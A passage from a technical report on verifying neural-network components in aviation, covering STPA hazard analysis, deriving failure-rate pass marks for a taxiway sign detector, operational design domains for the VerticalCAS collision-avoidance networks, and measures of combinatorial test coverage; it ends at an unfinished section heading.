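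The team wrote a countermeasure for each cause. For the flaps, the operator has to know the stall speed, compare two displays at critical moments and say each command aloud before giving it. When a countermeasure was to verify that a function worked, the team moved it to a list of potential test points. A tester can also build a scenario directly from the causes, such as a slow approach with the airspeed display reading ten knots too high.

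That aircraft had no learned component, but analysts can also apply STPA to a neural network by treating it as another controller. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an analysis done before flight tests of the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed military aircraft that neural networks flew in July 2023. The analysts assumed that the network "could do anything at any time" and examined whether the protections around it would be sufficient.

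One protection, the command limiter, kept each of the network's commands within a permitted range. The analysts noticed that it did not account for combinations of commands or for earlier commands. The network could therefore send a series of permitted commands that made the aircraft swing back and forth more and more widely. An engineer can test for this in a simulator by feeding such a series to the limiter, without waiting for the network to produce one.

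The aircraft switched the network off if it flew beyond certain speed or altitude limits. The team could not easily change these limits, so they could test the cut-off only by flying to the real ones. Bowers and Thomas recommend making the limits adjustable and involving testers earlier in the design.

Their slides also use a teaching example to show how STPA can identify a combination of conditions to test. An autonomous aircraft abandons its landing when it has too little fuel for another attempt. It has no measurement of the wind on the ground, so it infers a strong crosswind there from its sideslip at altitude. The test scenario combines low fuel, a strong crosswind at altitude and light wind at the landing site. A tester who varied one condition at a time would miss the problem, because the aircraft lands normally when only the fuel is low, and has enough fuel to go around when only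 the wind aloft is strong.

The sign detector's main command is the alert. The following unsafe control actions are invented examples, but each leads to a testable situation.

| How the alert is unsafe | Example | Situation to test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No alert near a no-entry sign | Signs in glare, under snow or partly hidden |
| Given when it should not be | Alert for a sign that applies to a neighbouring taxiway | Junctions where a no-entry sign is visible but off the aircraft's route |
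| Too late | Alert after the last point at which the crew can stop | Approach at 30 knots, with the sign coming into view at 85 metres |
| Stops too soon | Alert ends while the aircraft is still heading for the sign | Sign disappears behind a vehicle or out of the camera's view in a turn |

In the neighbouring taxiway row, the network finds a real sign and classifies it correctly, and the confirmation rule works, but the crew still gets a wrong warning. A fault tree that contains only component failures has no event for this case, and a test of detection accuracy would count it as a success.

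Part of the work of turning an analysis into tests can be automated. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) turns STPA results into a state machine of safe behaviour and generates test cases from it. This suits conventional software better than a vision network, because whether the network finds a sign depends on how the sign looks in the image. A state machine can contain the condition "sign present", but someone still has to decide what the sign looks like.

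*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends the analysis to the component's training. In its example, a car's emergency braking component fails to send the right command because its developers left something out of the reward function, the score it learned from. The equivalent for the sign detector might be a training set without snow. Engineers who trace a missed alert back to training can check the training data as well as add a test.

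STPA does not produce a pass mark. Its handbook favours engineering judgement over numerical probabilities, and McCafferty and Bumgardner found this useful because nobody on their team could dismiss an operator's mistake as too unlikely to consider. But a learned component will fail some tests, so someone has to decide how many failures are acceptable.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another and a separate safety filter would correct dangerous commands. The requirements include that the filter shall prevent a breach of safe separation and shall act only when necessary. The paper leaves it to the design process to set how often the filter may miss a dangerous command or correct a safe one. Some planned tests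 of the filter use a scripted controller in place of the network, which makes sense because a well-trained network may rarely send the commands that the filter has to stop.

Aviation authorities are interested in STPA but have not settled how to use it. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes exercises in which experts from the FAA, EASA, NASA and other bodies applied STPA to real systems and found flaws that teams using standard methods had overlooked. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it comes largely from surveys of participants, the exercises were limited in scope, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. At the time, the FAA had no guidance for manufacturers that wanted to base a submission on STPA.

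### From safety objective to pass mark

Engineers derive the pass mark from the fault tree. The objective of 10⁻³ malfunctions of the alert per flight hour allows 4 × 10⁻³ over a four-hour flight. The learned component's share is a tenth of that, or 4 × 10⁻⁴. The tree also covers malfunctions of the warning system and the controller, and other random hardware failures. Each flight has two taxi operations, with one sign counted in each, so halving the component's share gives Pai's target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation.

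This target applies to the whole component, but developers measure the network one image at a time. The confirmation rule connects the two. Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image, and let k be the number of detections, out of twelve, that the component needs to confirm a sign. The component loses the sign if the network misses it in 13 − k images or more. If every image is an independent trial with the same p, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and

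P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 13 − k to 12.

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. Suppose k is 6, so the seventh miss loses the sign, and p is 0.1. The probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Exactly eight misses add 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the remaining terms are negligible. The total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target.

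Pai adopts these values as requirements. The component shall confirm a sign when it has at least 6 detections, and the network shall have at most a 0.1 chance of missing the sign in one image. With the same confirmation rule, the component would only just meet the target if the chance of a miss were p = 0.124. Pai makes 0.124 the limit for the generalisation error and 0.1 the limit for the miss rate on test data. The difference leaves some room for error in estimating the generalisation error, which nobody can measure exactly.

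The formula also shows what other confirmation rules would do.

| Detections needed | Missed signs if p = 0.1 | Missed signs if p = 0.19 | Largest p that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.172 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.124 |
| 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻² | 0.083 |

When p, the miss rate on single images, is 0.1, each extra detection the rule requires makes a missed sign 10 to 15 times as likely. If the rule requires six detections, a rise in p from 0.1 to 0.124 makes missed signs four times as frequent, so a tester has to measure p precisely.

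Pai adds a limit on the share of misses within one twelve-image window. The limit is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by twelve, or 0.187, so three or more misses in a window exceed it. A network with p at exactly 0.1 would exceed it on about 11% of signs while still confirming nearly all of them. Exceeding the limit is therefore a better reason to investigate than to fail a test.

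The weakest assumption is independence, because successive images of one sign are nearly the same. Pai concedes this, but replies that the formula is only for setting requirements and that the team must verify the component on real, correlated sequences. This answer works only if the team checks whole sequences against the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. A network that misses every image of one sign in ten, and no others, also has a per-image miss rate of 0.1, but it never detects a tenth of the signs.

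### The 2024 figures, recomputed

Dmitriev and colleagues set looser limits for the same system in 2024. Pai reports that they allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19 per image and confirmed a sign after 5 detections. They used a Poisson distribution but acknowledged that a binomial one would be more precise. A Poisson distribution is a good approximation when misses are rare, but 19% is not rare, and the distribution assigns some probability to more than twelve misses in twelve images.

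With the five-detection rule and a miss-rate limit of 0.19, the binomial formula gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs, twice the target. Keeping the rule but lowering the limit to 0.17 would fix this by halving the number of missed signs, and it would be a small change for the network's developers.

The original choice would probably still have met the safety objective. With two signs per flight, it gives 8 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, and the objective for the whole alert is 10⁻³. The component would have exceeded its share of the budget, but engineers could have reduced the share of another part of the tree to compensate. On a system with a catastrophic failure condition, the margin would be far smaller, and a factor of two could matter a great deal.

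### Whether fixed software can have a failure probability

All of this depends on putting a failure probability for a learned component into a fault tree, although the recommended practice, ARP4761, uses such probabilities only for hardware. Pai defends this by arguing that the model is fixed but its inputs arrive at random. Pai adds that the tree here specifies what the component must achieve, and that showing the component has achieved it is a separate task.

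The reply is convincing for an average over many flights, but the number differs from a hardware failure rate. Suppose the network always misses one kind of sign, which accounts for one sign in 5,000. The average miss rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴, equal to the target, yet an aircraft based at an airport with such a sign will miss it on every approach. Replacing the computer would not help, because every aircraft in the fleet carries the same network.

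Redundancy is a problem for the same reason. Two copies of one network that receive the same image will fail together every time, so engineers cannot multiply their failure probabilities under AND logic.

The figure depends on the surroundings, so someone also has to describe them. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimates how often a network fails to detect a runway, assuming that glide slope angles are normally distributed around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. It suggests learning the distribution from historical flight data for a more accurate result.

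For some networks, engineers can avoid probabilities. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes checking every point in a discretised input space, so that nobody has to estimate how the network will perform on inputs outside the test set. It argues that this would satisfy an objective on verifying generalisation after training in EASA's proposed Issue 3. It also notes that statistical theory gives bounds too loose to be useful for large networks. An exhaustive check is practical for a network with a few numerical inputs, as a collision-avoidance network might have, but not for one that takes camera images, because there are far too many possible images.

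Some form of failure probability is therefore hard to avoid for camera systems. Pai expects authorities to require manufacturers to allocate quantitative safety objectives to learned components. However, Pai finds nothing in the available guidance, including EASA's Issue 2, that explains how to derive performance requirements from these objectives.

### What the pass mark leaves out

Pai's derivation covers only missed signs. The fault-tree event also includes false confirmations, but the calculation considers only taxi runs where a sign is present and assigns the whole budget to misses. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic and suggests a multinomial model, which would handle several kinds of wrong answer at once.

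A confirmation rule that requires fewer detections misses fewer signs but raises more false alerts. If the network mistakes a red board for a no-entry sign in a tenth of images, independently each time, a six-detection rule would raise a false alert on 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ of passes and a five-detection rule on 4.3 × 10⁻³, about eight times as many. A team needs limits for both missed signs and false alerts to choose sensibly between the rules.

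Disturbed images are missing too. Pai assumes a working, calibrated and firmly mounted camera, no transmission errors, no objects that resemble the sign, and pre-processing that adds nothing unwanted to the image. The 0.1 limit does not apply when any of these assumptions fails, so a tester can build robustness tests by breaking them, for example by knocking the camera out of position, dropping an image in transmission or showing a board that resembles the sign.

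Pai suggests that later work divide the permitted generalisation error into one part for disturbed or abnormal inputs and another for ordinary new ones. If the total were 0.124, for example, a team might reserve 0.03 for disturbed images and require the network's error to stay below 0.094 on the rest. To measure the first part, the team would need to know how common disturbances are in service, which is often harder to find out than how the network responds to them.

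The method also needs an output that is either right or wrong. A camera system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline estimates a distance, and every estimate is slightly off. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes a pass mark based on the exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is larger than a set threshold. Engineers can measure this rate, but they cannot put it directly into a fault tree. If a system makes ten estimates a second and one in a thousand has an error above the threshold, it makes 36 bad estimates an hour. Spread across the hour, these might not affect the aircraft's path, but 36 in a row would make the aircraft steer by a wrong position for 3.6 seconds. The thesis leaves converting the exceedance rate to a failure probability per flight hour for future work.

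## Describing the conditions that tests must cover

A pass mark such as one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations means little until engineers have decided which taxi operations count. They record that decision in the operational design domain (ODD). For a camera system, the list of conditions is long, and nobody can be sure it is complete. A collision-avoidance network takes only a few numbers as input, so its ODD is easier to follow from start to finish.

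### VerticalCAS and its five variables

Airliners carry a system that alerts pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its planned successor, the ACAS X family, selects advisories using a huge table of precomputed scores. The table is hard to fit into the memory of certified aircraft computers, so researchers have tried to compress it into neural networks. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built VerticalCAS, an open-source system modelled on an early version of ACAS X, because parts of ACAS X were not public.

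Once a second, VerticalCAS gives the pilot one of nine advisories, from "clear of conflict" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 feet per minute". It aims to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Its choice depends on five variables:

- the altitude of the other aircraft, the intruder, relative to the pilot's own
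- the own aircraft's vertical rate
- the intruder's vertical rate
- τ, the time in seconds until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation
- the previous advisory, which stops the system from contradicting itself from one second to the next.

Each of the nine possible previous advisories has its own network. Together the networks take up 103 kilobytes, compared with 1.22 gigabytes for the table, and they choose the correct advisory 94.9% of the time. Julian and Kochenderfer made these networks smaller by assuming that the intruder flies level, which removed its vertical rate from the inputs. The networks therefore cover fewer encounters than the table.

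Later studies reuse the variables with different ranges. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) defines an ODD for the vertical part of pyCASX, a Python system that combines vertical and horizontal advisories. Stefani and colleagues used narrower ranges in their April 2026 paper on coverage.

| Variable | Julian and Kochenderfer | Stefani and colleagues | Werner and colleagues |
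|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude, feet | −8,000 to 8,000 | −1,500 to 1,500 | −10,000 to 10,000 |
| Own vertical rate, feet per minute | −6,000 to 6,000 | −3,200 to 3,200 | −5,000 to 5,000 |
| Intruder's vertical rate, feet per minute | −6,000 to 6,000 | −3,200 to 3,200 | −5,000 to 5,000 |
| τ, seconds | 0 to 40 | 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | nine values | not listed |

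### From the concept of operations to the model's inputs

Werner and colleagues begin with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for what, and in which situations. PyCASX gives pilots last-resort advice during cruise. Both aircraft must broadcast their GPS positions, and the pilots decide whether they can follow an advisory safely. The concept should also describe situations outside the system's intended conditions, so that users know what happens then.

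EASA calls the operating conditions for the whole system the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for those of the learned component, whereas the car industry uses "ODD" for the whole vehicle. For pyCASX, the operational domain includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots and vertical rates up to 5,000 feet per minute. It excludes adverse weather.

The team then divides the system into functions. Conventional equipment finds the other aircraft and displays the advisory, and only the functions that work out the best advisory use learned models. The engineers then check whether each system condition matters to the vertical model. They exclude latitude and longitude as irrelevant, and they also exclude terrain because a separate system warns about the ground.

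Engineers need to translate some conditions into the model's inputs. The model takes the difference between the two aircraft's altitudes as input, so the engineers replaced absolute altitude with relative altitude and calculated its range from the other limits. If each aircraft can climb or descend at 5,000 feet per minute, the two can close a gap of 10,000 feet in 60 seconds.

Finally, the engineers look for conditions that the system description missed. They consider sensor errors, search relevant standards and existing datasets, and draw a diagram of everything involved in an encounter. For pyCASX, drawing the diagram led them to add the pilot's reaction time. The finished ODD has 16 entries. Independent experts should then review it.

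In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Werner and colleagues assessed the method on their own example and judged that it fully met 72.2% of the requirements they had drawn from EASA's objectives and partly met the rest. They also compared their ODD for pyCASX's horizontal model with one from EASA's MLEAP project, which had six variables but did not include distributions or how quickly the aircraft could turn.

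### What an entry needs

A tester needs more than a name and a range. An entry for relative altitude might look like the one below, in which the distribution is invented and the rest is adapted from the studies above.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Parameter | Intruder's altitude minus own altitude, in feet |
| Range | −10,000 to 10,000 |
| Distribution | Share of encounters at each relative altitude, from a year of air traffic records |
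| Relation to other parameters | Large differences matter only when enough time remains to close them |
| Source | GPS for the own aircraft, radio broadcast for the intruder |
| Justification | Two aircraft can close 10,000 feet in 60 seconds at their maximum vertical rates |

The parameter τ needs an exact definition. Julian and Kochenderfer define it as the time to loss of horizontal separation, but Stefani and colleagues define it as the time to the closest point of approach. When one aircraft slowly overtakes another on the same track, closing at 50 feet per second, the two definitions differ by 10 seconds.

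A written justification lets a reviewer check the range. Julian and Kochenderfer's limits are justified, since two aircraft closing at 12,000 feet per minute cover 8,000 feet in 40 seconds. Stefani and colleagues' altitude range is too narrow. It stops at 1,500 feet, but an aircraft climbing at 3,200 feet per minute could reach a level intruder 2,500 feet above it within 60 seconds. They explain that they wanted to demonstrate a process and did not focus on the numbers.

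The pyCASX entry for climb performance requires the own aircraft to be capable of a vertical rate of at least 2,000 feet per minute. An aircraft that only just meets this condition could not follow VerticalCAS's strongest climb advisory, which requires 2,500 feet per minute. Either the limit is too low, or the test set needs encounters in which the aircraft cannot follow the advisory.

Relations between parameters matter because a list of ranges describes a box, and many combinations inside the box are impossible or harmless. For an intruder in level flight, Stefani and colleagues calculate the greatest altitude difference that could still lead to a near mid-air collision:

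h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 · τ/60), with h in feet and τ in seconds.

At a τ of 10 seconds, the limit is 633 feet, so an altitude difference of 1,400 feet poses no danger, even though both values are within their ranges. Relations like this reduce the work when testers divide the variables into cells and track which combinations they have tried.

The distribution is the hardest part to fill in. Werner and colleagues gave one only for constants, because they expected the other distributions to depend on data not yet collected. If engineers copy the distribution from their own dataset, any later comparison between the two will be circular, because they will always match. The distribution should come from an independent source, such as traffic records.

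### Normal inputs, limits and surprises

Once the limits exist, engineers can classify inputs by where they fall. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) proposed categories that they expect the forthcoming standard ED-324/ARP6983 to use. The paper groups the parameters of an operational design domain (ODD) into three kinds: the environment, such as wind and brightness; aircraft operation, such as altitude and pitch; and system health, such as a failed sensor.

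The paper is conceptual and uses a worked example instead of an experiment. In the example, a learned component assists during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The engineers have too little data from airports below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. The table classifies inputs relative to the model, and its last two examples are invented.

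| Kind of input | Meaning | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD | Mach 0.2 at 5,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Corner case | Parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Outlier, or out-of-ODD | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level |
| Inlier | Wrong data that look normal | 3,000 metres recorded as 3,000 feet |
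| Novelty | Inside the listed ranges, but an unlisted condition should have excluded it | Mach 0.2 at 5,000 feet with ice on the wings |

The category affects how testers judge the result. The model has to give correct outputs for nominal inputs, edge cases and feasible corner cases. For a take-off below sea level, the component should detect that the model does not apply and respond in some other way. This take-off is a corner case for the component, so it still belongs in the component's tests.

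Some corner cases are infeasible even though each parameter value is possible on its own. For example, an airliner cannot safely fly at its maximum Mach number at sea level. A team that generates corner cases automatically needs to know how the parameters are related to filter out the infeasible ones.

An input is outside the ODD if it falls outside the written limits, and out of distribution if it is unlike the training data. If the ODD for the sign detector includes snow but the training set has almost no snowy images, a snowy sign is inside the ODD but out of distribution, and the model still has to detect it. The terms are easy to confuse because some researchers use "out-of-distribution" for any input outside the ODD.

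### Deriving the ODD from data

Experts may not know how the parameters of a complicated system constrain one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, draw the boundary from recorded operating conditions. They centre a bell-shaped function on each recorded point. Its value, the affinity, is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, they combine the affinities to all N recorded points:

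α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)).

If a condition x has an affinity of 0.5 to one point, 0.4 to another and almost none to the rest, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition counts as inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold. The spacing of the recorded points determines the width of each bell, so isolated points have little influence. If engineers know that some conditions are outside the ODD, the algorithm narrows the nearby bells until the affinity at those conditions is low enough.

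Christensen and colleagues tried this on 622,110 recorded states from a vertical collision-avoidance system whose true ODD they already knew. They set the threshold to exclude about 10% of valid recorded conditions, then classified a million new samples. More than 99% of the accepted samples were inside the true ODD, but the method accepted only 59% of the samples inside the ODD, large parts of which the recordings did not cover.

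In a separate trial, they left a region out of the recorded data and tested the method on points from that region. It wrongly accepted 4.2% of them. This fell to 0.55% when the method was given examples marking the region as out of bounds. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data, wrongly accepted 54.7%.

The method is therefore good at excluding conditions for which there is no data. This is a drawback for planning tests, because the valid conditions it excludes are the ones where nobody has any experience. The boundary also includes unsafe conditions that appear in the recordings. Christensen and colleagues intend the method to support expert judgement, and it seems most useful as a check on a list that experts have written.

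### Adding probabilities

A boundary does not show how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) adds a probability distribution to an ontology, a structured description of the things in the environment, their properties and their relations. The number of probabilities makes this difficult. The six road-sign features mentioned earlier have 1,728 combinations, and few teams could estimate how often each one occurs.

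Wiesbrock asks engineers for the frequency of each grade of each feature separately and a simple description of how the features depend on one another. The road signs need only 21 frequencies. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. For example, suppose a tenth of taxi runs take place in fog, a fifth take place at dusk, and fog is twice as likely at dusk as at other times. Fog and dusk then coincide on 3.3% of runs, compared with 2% if they were independent.

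Testers can draw representative test cases from such a model and calculate how many they need for a given level of confidence. Wiesbrock demonstrates this modelling on automatic trains, where engineers can describe the track, signals and crossings in advance. An airport has a similar structure, but engineers would still have to find the frequencies and justify the dependencies. An error in either would affect every test set drawn from the model.

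### Factors that nobody listed

None of these methods can reveal a factor that nobody recorded or thought of. Werner and colleagues use tables in which any unlisted condition is assumed to have no effect on the system. They require engineers to validate that assumption later, but measuring coverage cannot help with this, as the railway images without a fog label showed.

The previous advisory determines which of the nine networks runs, and each network has its own 4,053,465 training points, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. But Werner and colleagues do not list the previous advisory, and Stefani and colleagues left it out of their August 2026 ODD for simplicity. If every test were a single state with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory, the test set could cover that ODD completely without running the other eight networks.

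Engineers can also list a factor but assume it has no effect. The pyCASX ODD has entries for pilot reaction time and GPS error but sets both to zero, so no test within this ODD would include a delay in the pilot's reaction. If a pilot took 3 seconds to react, as Pai assumes for the sign detector, two aircraft closing vertically at 10,000 feet per minute would lose 500 feet of separation before the pilot acted.

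Engineers are less likely to omit conditions if they get expert reviews, use data from other projects and trace the signal from the outside world to the model. Going through each of Kaakai and colleagues' three groups also helps, since a team that thinks only about weather may forget failed sensors. Engineers discover other omissions only once the system is in service. In the take-off example, heavy cargo aircraft can often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the engineers would have to exclude those aircraft or raise the limit.

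### Is a robustness failure a gap in the ODD?

Machine-learning researchers usually treat robustness separately from generalisation. Pai argues that, for safety purposes, a model that fails on disturbed or abnormal inputs has an inadequately defined ODD and input distribution. Similar reasoning applies to conventional software under DO-178C. If a program crashes when it receives a negative height, the requirements are at fault because they should have specified what the program must do with that input. Engineers should therefore include abnormal inputs and their frequencies in the ODD, and count the resulting failures in the model's overall failure probability.

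Describing errors by their size works well for VerticalCAS because its inputs are four numbers and a category. Engineers can describe every altitude error this way without knowing its cause. They might add an entry for errors of up to 100 feet. A tester would then give the model a relative altitude of 300 feet when the true figure is 200, and judge the advisory against the true figure. The error needs its own entry even though 300 feet is already within the altitude range, because the correct advisory depends on where the intruder really is.

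Images are much harder because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Engineers therefore list causes of disturbance, such as rain, glare and vibration. Suppose that de-icing fluid smears the camera window, bends the outline of a no-entry sign and makes the detector miss it. The engineers can then add "smeared window" to the ODD. Pai's diagnosis would fit this or any similar failure, because an analyst can always name the missing condition afterwards. It does not help a tester think of the smear beforehand or estimate how often it will happen.

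Engineers can partly solve this problem by defining disturbances in terms of their effect on the image. An ODD could include any blur up to three pixels wide and any obstruction covering up to a tenth of the image. These limits would cover many insects, water drops and smears that nobody had listed. They would not cover a smear that bends straight lines, and they give no frequencies to use in a fault tree. Generous limits also create tests that are impossible to pass, since a distant sign may be only 10 pixels high and a small obstruction could hide it completely.

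Some failures do not fit Pai's diagnosis. A model may detect a sign in one clear daylight image and miss it in another that differs by a few barely visible shades. Both images are well inside the ODD and the requirement is clear, so the fault is in the model and rewriting the ODD would not fix it.

Pai's view is most useful as a rule for how to account for disturbances. If engineers can name a disturbance, they should record it with its frequency and count failures under it against the safety objective. For disturbances they cannot name, they need protection outside the model, such as the crew's lookout, and they should not claim in the safety assessment that the tests cover these disturbances.

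## Measuring whether tests cover the combinations of conditions

An ODD lists conditions separately, but an aircraft can encounter several at once. A sign detector might handle dusk, a wet taxiway and snow on a sign individually, yet fail when all three occur together. *AutoODD* (2025) warns that systems using learned models to detect other aircraft may likewise fail only under particular combinations of weather, lighting and background. Its experiment on AirTrack, one such system, had 1,440 possible combinations to search.

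Each new condition multiplies the number of combinations. The pyCASX ODD has 16 entries. With only four grades for each entry, there would be 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, combinations, and simulating them all at one per second would take 136 years. Testers therefore try a small fraction and need to measure how much of the ODD it covers. Each available measure leaves something out to keep the task manageable.

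### Pairs and triples

Engineers who test conventional software often cover every combination of a few conditions at a time. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) describes the tool for this, the covering array. A covering array is a list of tests, as short as possible, in which every combination of values for any t conditions appears at least once. The number t is the array's strength, and pairwise testing uses a strength of 2.

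Here is an invented array for the sign detector, with four conditions and three values for each.

| Test | Light | Visibility | Sign | Taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Clean | Dry |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Snow on it | Wet |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Half hidden | Snowy |
| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Snow on it | Snowy |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Half hidden | Dry |
| 6 | Dusk | Fog | Clean | Wet |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Half hidden | Wet |
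| 8 | Night | Rain | Clean | Snowy |
| 9 | Night | Fog | Snow on it | Dry |

There are 81 full combinations and 54 pairs of values. Each of the nine tests contains six pairs, and no pair repeats, so the tests cover all 54. However, test 5 requires rain on a dry taxiway, which is impossible. A tester can replace it with two tests at dusk with a half-hidden sign, one in rain on a wet taxiway and one in clear air on a dry taxiway. The resulting ten tests cover all 53 possible pairs.

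Suppose the detector fails only at dusk, on a wet taxiway, with snow on the sign. Test 6 has dusk with a wet taxiway, test 4 has dusk with snow on the sign, and test 2 has a wet taxiway with snow on the sign. No test has all three, so the detector passes every test. To be sure of catching this fault, the tester needs an array of strength 3, which takes at least 27 tests.

The usual argument for stopping at a low strength is empirical. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation* cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. Those studies covered conventional software, where a few conditions in one branch of the code are often enough to cause a failure. A neural network combines contributions from the whole image, and nothing in its structure prevents a failure from needing more than four conditions. For example, five mild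 difficulties that are harmless in pairs could together push a sign's score below the detection threshold.

Research on combinatorial testing listed by NIST, the American standards institute, includes studies of systems closer to learned ones. In one study, researchers planted faults in driver-assistance systems and found that choosing scenarios by interaction coverage greatly reduced the testing effort without making the tests less effective. In another, three-way tests found every type of fault, while random and search-based tests failed to do so in some experiments. These results favour combinatorial testing over picking scenarios at random, but planted faults may be simpler than those that arise in training.

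Engineers have also applied combinatorial testing to images. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* separates what is in a scene from how it looks, then uses an open-source tool to generate test sets of reasonable size with guaranteed coverage. Its examples come from automated driving. Diemert's CACTus framework models the ODD in a similar way and derives a manageable set of scenarios. Stefani and colleagues credit CACTus with showing that combinatorial testing and expert judgement can together shrink the scenario space, but note that the framework does not measure whether the scenarios occur in realistic proportions.

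Pairwise coverage also ignores differences within a value. "Snow on it" could mean a light dusting or a sign that is almost white, and either would count as covering the pair.

### Cells, hulls, spheres and densities

Quantities such as altitude and time are continuous, so testers have to divide each range into intervals before they can count combinations, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out. A cell is a combination of one interval from each condition, and cell coverage is the share of cells that contain a test.

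EASA and Collins Aerospace tried such a check in ForMuLA, a project on formal methods that ended in 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the example was a deep-learning model that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last, for use in maintenance on the ground. As Stefani and colleagues describe the check, engineers divide the ODD into subspaces and confirm that each contains enough examples. They consider it the closest existing method to a test of completeness, but they find large gaps in it. The ForMuLA report does not specify how finely to divide the ODD. It demonstrates the check on only two conditions, the mission pattern and the operating environment, and relies on visual inspection of a plot to assess the result.

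ForMuLA supports the check with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each condition's range into as many intervals as there are samples and uses each interval once. The samples cover each condition well but very few of the combinations. With 100 samples and three conditions, every interval of every condition gets a sample, but only 100 of the million combinations of intervals do.

Other measures use the positions of the tests directly instead of using cells. Hirschle, Kirov and colleagues compared several in *Coverage-Driven Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning Assurance* (2024), and Stefani and colleagues summarise the results. The simplest measure is the volume of the convex hull around the tests, divided by the volume of the ODD. It doesn't depend on what is inside the hull. If a tester of VerticalCAS considers only relative altitude and the time τ, the ODD is a rectangle,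 and four tests at its corners score 100% even with none in the middle. Hulls also take much more computation as the number of conditions grows.

A second measure draws a sphere around each test and counts the volume inside the spheres as covered. The result depends heavily on the radius, which someone has to choose. Suppose τ runs from 0 to 60 seconds, with a test every 10 seconds, including both ends. If each test covers one second on either side, the seven tests cover 14 seconds, of which 12 are within the range. If each covers five seconds on either side, they cover −5 to 65 seconds, which is 117% of the length of the range. Hirschle and colleagues also found that a large radius can give coverage above 100%.

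They preferred kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each test and adds the bumps to estimate how densely the tests fill each region. It worked better with many conditions and could show where tests were sparse. However, the width of the bump matters just as the radius did. If each bump is several seconds wide, the bumps from neighbouring tests hide a gap between 29 and 31 seconds. Spheres and bumps also need a common scale, so someone has to decide how many feet of altitude count as the same distance as one second. A category such as the previous advisory can't sensibly be put on that scale.

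Cells are useful as certification evidence because an auditor can check them. The result is a list of empty combinations, and a tester can fill or explain each one.

### What the MLEAP project found

EASA paid Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to carry out a broader trial of such methods. They published the results in *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of EASA's MLEAP project. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, and drew on more than 80 publications and tools. They tried the most promising methods first on small datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones.

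The team found almost no tools designed to measure completeness, so engineers have to build indicators from general quantities, such as entropy or the similarity between samples. None of the methods could isolate the effect of even some of the factors. The methods gave usable information about images and tables of numbers, but the trial on numerical representations of speech "did not yield helpful results". The team dismissed few methods outright, but it concluded that none was sufficient alone and that all needed careful interpretation by experts.

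This is discouraging for anyone who hoped to put a single completeness figure in a certification file. The team explains that an objective estimate requires knowing everything the component could encounter, which is rarely possible for camera images.

### Counting cells for VerticalCAS

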